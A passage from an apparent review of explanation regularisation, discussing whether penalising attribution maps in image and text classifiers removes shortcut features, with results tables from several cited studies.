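Suppose the object covers 49 of an image's 196 patches, and a model classifies by the average redness of all the patches. Each patch has the same influence, so 75% of the attribution lies outside the object. If training then makes the model average redness over only the 49 object patches, the attribution outside the object falls to zero and the map looks perfect. But an even red tint across the image raises the average by the same amount over 49 patches as over 196, so the model relies on the tint as much as before.

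Training on masked images doesn't solve this either, because the object keeps its tint when the background is removed. The model can still learn the class from the colour of the clothing. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues conclude more generally that corrections based on marked image regions are possible only for biases with a specific location.

A shortcut can also lie inside the mask, like the elephant's skin texture in the first section. Alignment would even reward a model for using it, since doing so makes the map match the outline.

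The pneumonia task probably combined both problems. Average X-rays from the two directions differ in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso. A network could therefore infer the direction from lung tissue inside the expert's box, and a penalty outside the box would not prevent this. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the root cause of poor generalisation may not always be tied to a location in the image.

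Even a perfectly faithful map may not show which feature within a region the model uses. If a map highlights only the lungs, the model may be recognising pneumonia or the direction of the X-ray. Telling these apart requires changing the suspected feature while leaving the rest of the lungs as they are.

### Maps that were not in the loss

If a penalty changes the model itself, maps computed by other methods should show the change. Dembinsky and colleagues compared six methods. Training on plain gradients similarly improved the maps from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but its effects on occlusion, LIME and SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) were weaker and less consistent. Those three methods cover parts of the image and record how the output changes. If the model had stopped using the background, covering it should have affected the output less, and their maps should have changed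 too.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, made the same kind of comparison on a text transformer. They trained it to classify short film reviews as positive or negative, penalising it when its map did not match the words people consider relevant, and tested it on other reviews. The middle columns of the table give the percentage chance that a map ranks a relevant word above an irrelevant one, so a random order would score 50. DecompX follows each word's contribution through all the layers. The last two columns are F1 scores on new kinds of review.

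| Map in the loss | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | DecompX | F1, long film reviews | F1, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Last-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 57.4 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| Rollout, enforced | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| Input × gradient, enforced | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 64.8 | 75.8 | 89.0 |

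When the loss included last-layer attention, the attention map improved by 43 points, but the other three maps hardly changed. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model had satisfied the penalty in its top layer while the lower layers kept using the same words. The model's average performance on new reviews still rose slightly, mainly because fewer of the 15 training runs turned out badly. If the other three maps are right, that improvement can't be due to a large change in which words the model used.

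Rollout covers every layer, which makes this harder for the model to do. Under the usual loss, however, the rollout penalty had little effect, even on the rollout map. Ferreira and colleagues then required the explanation loss to stay below a fixed bound ("enforced" in the table). All four maps now moved towards the relevant words, but F1 fell on both kinds of review. With input × gradient, it fell by 15 points on the long film reviews and varied widely between runs.

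This also complicates the first hypothesis, because making a model rely on the features people consider relevant may make it less accurate if those features leave out useful evidence. The enforced models may have lost too much context. The study covers one model and one task, with no planted shortcut, and it infers reliance from other maps instead of removing words. Its results for last-layer attention are still a good reason not to judge a correction by the map used in the loss.

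### Accuracy can rise for another reason

Ying, Hase and Bansal trained models to answer questions about images, using annotations that mark which regions matter for each question. The shifted test set had a different mix of question types. The table gives their results on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, for a model that works on detected image regions. The last two columns give the model's average confidence when it is given only irrelevant regions, and how often its answer stays the same when irrelevant regions are added to the relevant ones. All figures are percentages.

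| Training | Accuracy under shift | Accuracy, relevant regions only | Confidence, irrelevant regions only | Same answer with irrelevant regions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 77.9 |
| Invariance | 38.9 | 45.3 | 71.4 | 76.3 |
| Alignment | 41.6 | 61.2 | 64.2 | 79.5 |
| Sufficiency, random regions | 39.1 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 92.6 |
| Sufficiency, marked regions | 40.9 | 76.9 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
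| All four objectives | 43.8 | 76.7 | 43.6 | 91.7 |

Alignment alone raised accuracy under shift by 4.8 points, slightly more than Sufficiency did. Dembinsky and colleagues found the opposite order, so training on masked images is not always better than training the map.

Invariance also raised accuracy under shift by 2.1 points, but the model didn't become less dependent on irrelevant regions. It gave more confident answers when shown only those regions, and adding them changed its answers slightly more often. The accuracy gain alone would have wrongly suggested that the model relied on them less.

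More than half of the gain from Sufficiency appeared even when the regions to keep were chosen at random, which suggests that much of its benefit came from training on incomplete images. The full method, however, needed human marks to improve accuracy under shift. When all the objectives used random marks, accuracy fell to 33.3%, below ordinary training. Ying and colleagues ran this control because earlier methods for the same task had improved just as much with random marks as with human ones.

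They also looked at individual answers. Where the map was faithful, the model was right about 90% of the time if the map agreed closely with the human marks, and about 12.5% of the time if it agreed least. Where the map was unfaithful, agreement was almost unrelated to whether the model was right. A good-looking map is therefore useful only if it also describes the model, and penalising the map's appearance does not ensure this.

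Across their models, accuracy on ordinary test images had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy under shift, and adding their reliance measures did not improve predictions of how well a model would do under shift. Less reliance on irrelevant regions may still be desirable in itself.

### What this means for the ImageNet results

Chefer and colleagues' fine-tuned vision transformers gained an average of 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, far more than the 1.6 points gained from map penalties on the planted shortcuts. The results don't contradict each other, because the studies differ in almost every respect. Chefer and colleagues penalised GAE maps of large pretrained transformers, using outlines of objects in real photographs, and tested the models on natural shifts. Dembinsky and colleagues penalised input gradients, and their test images differed from the training images only in the planted shortcut.

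The gains on ImageNet-A show that fine-tuning changed the model's predictions as well as its maps. GAE draws on every layer, so it should be harder to correct the map by changing only the top layer. But fine-tuning with last-layer attention produced much of the same gain on ViT-B, and the text experiments show that a penalty on last-layer attention can leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged. None of the nine ImageNet test sets shows a background without its object, so they can't separate lower reliance on backgrounds from other improvements.

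*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. The study shifted the structure of attention in vision transformers by up to half the difference between two training methods, but robustness did not shift with it. However, the study changed the overall structure of attention and did not direct attention towards objects.

Other experiments support the first hypothesis. Ghitu and colleagues report that R⁴ led to 20% fewer errors on test images than earlier methods, and on Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut is known, even the older gradient penalty greatly raised worst-group accuracy. For vision transformers, the best evidence comes from the attention penalty of Trivedy and colleagues, which made their models much less sensitive to new backgrounds. They tested this by changing the backgrounds, so the result doesn't depend on whether any map is faithful.
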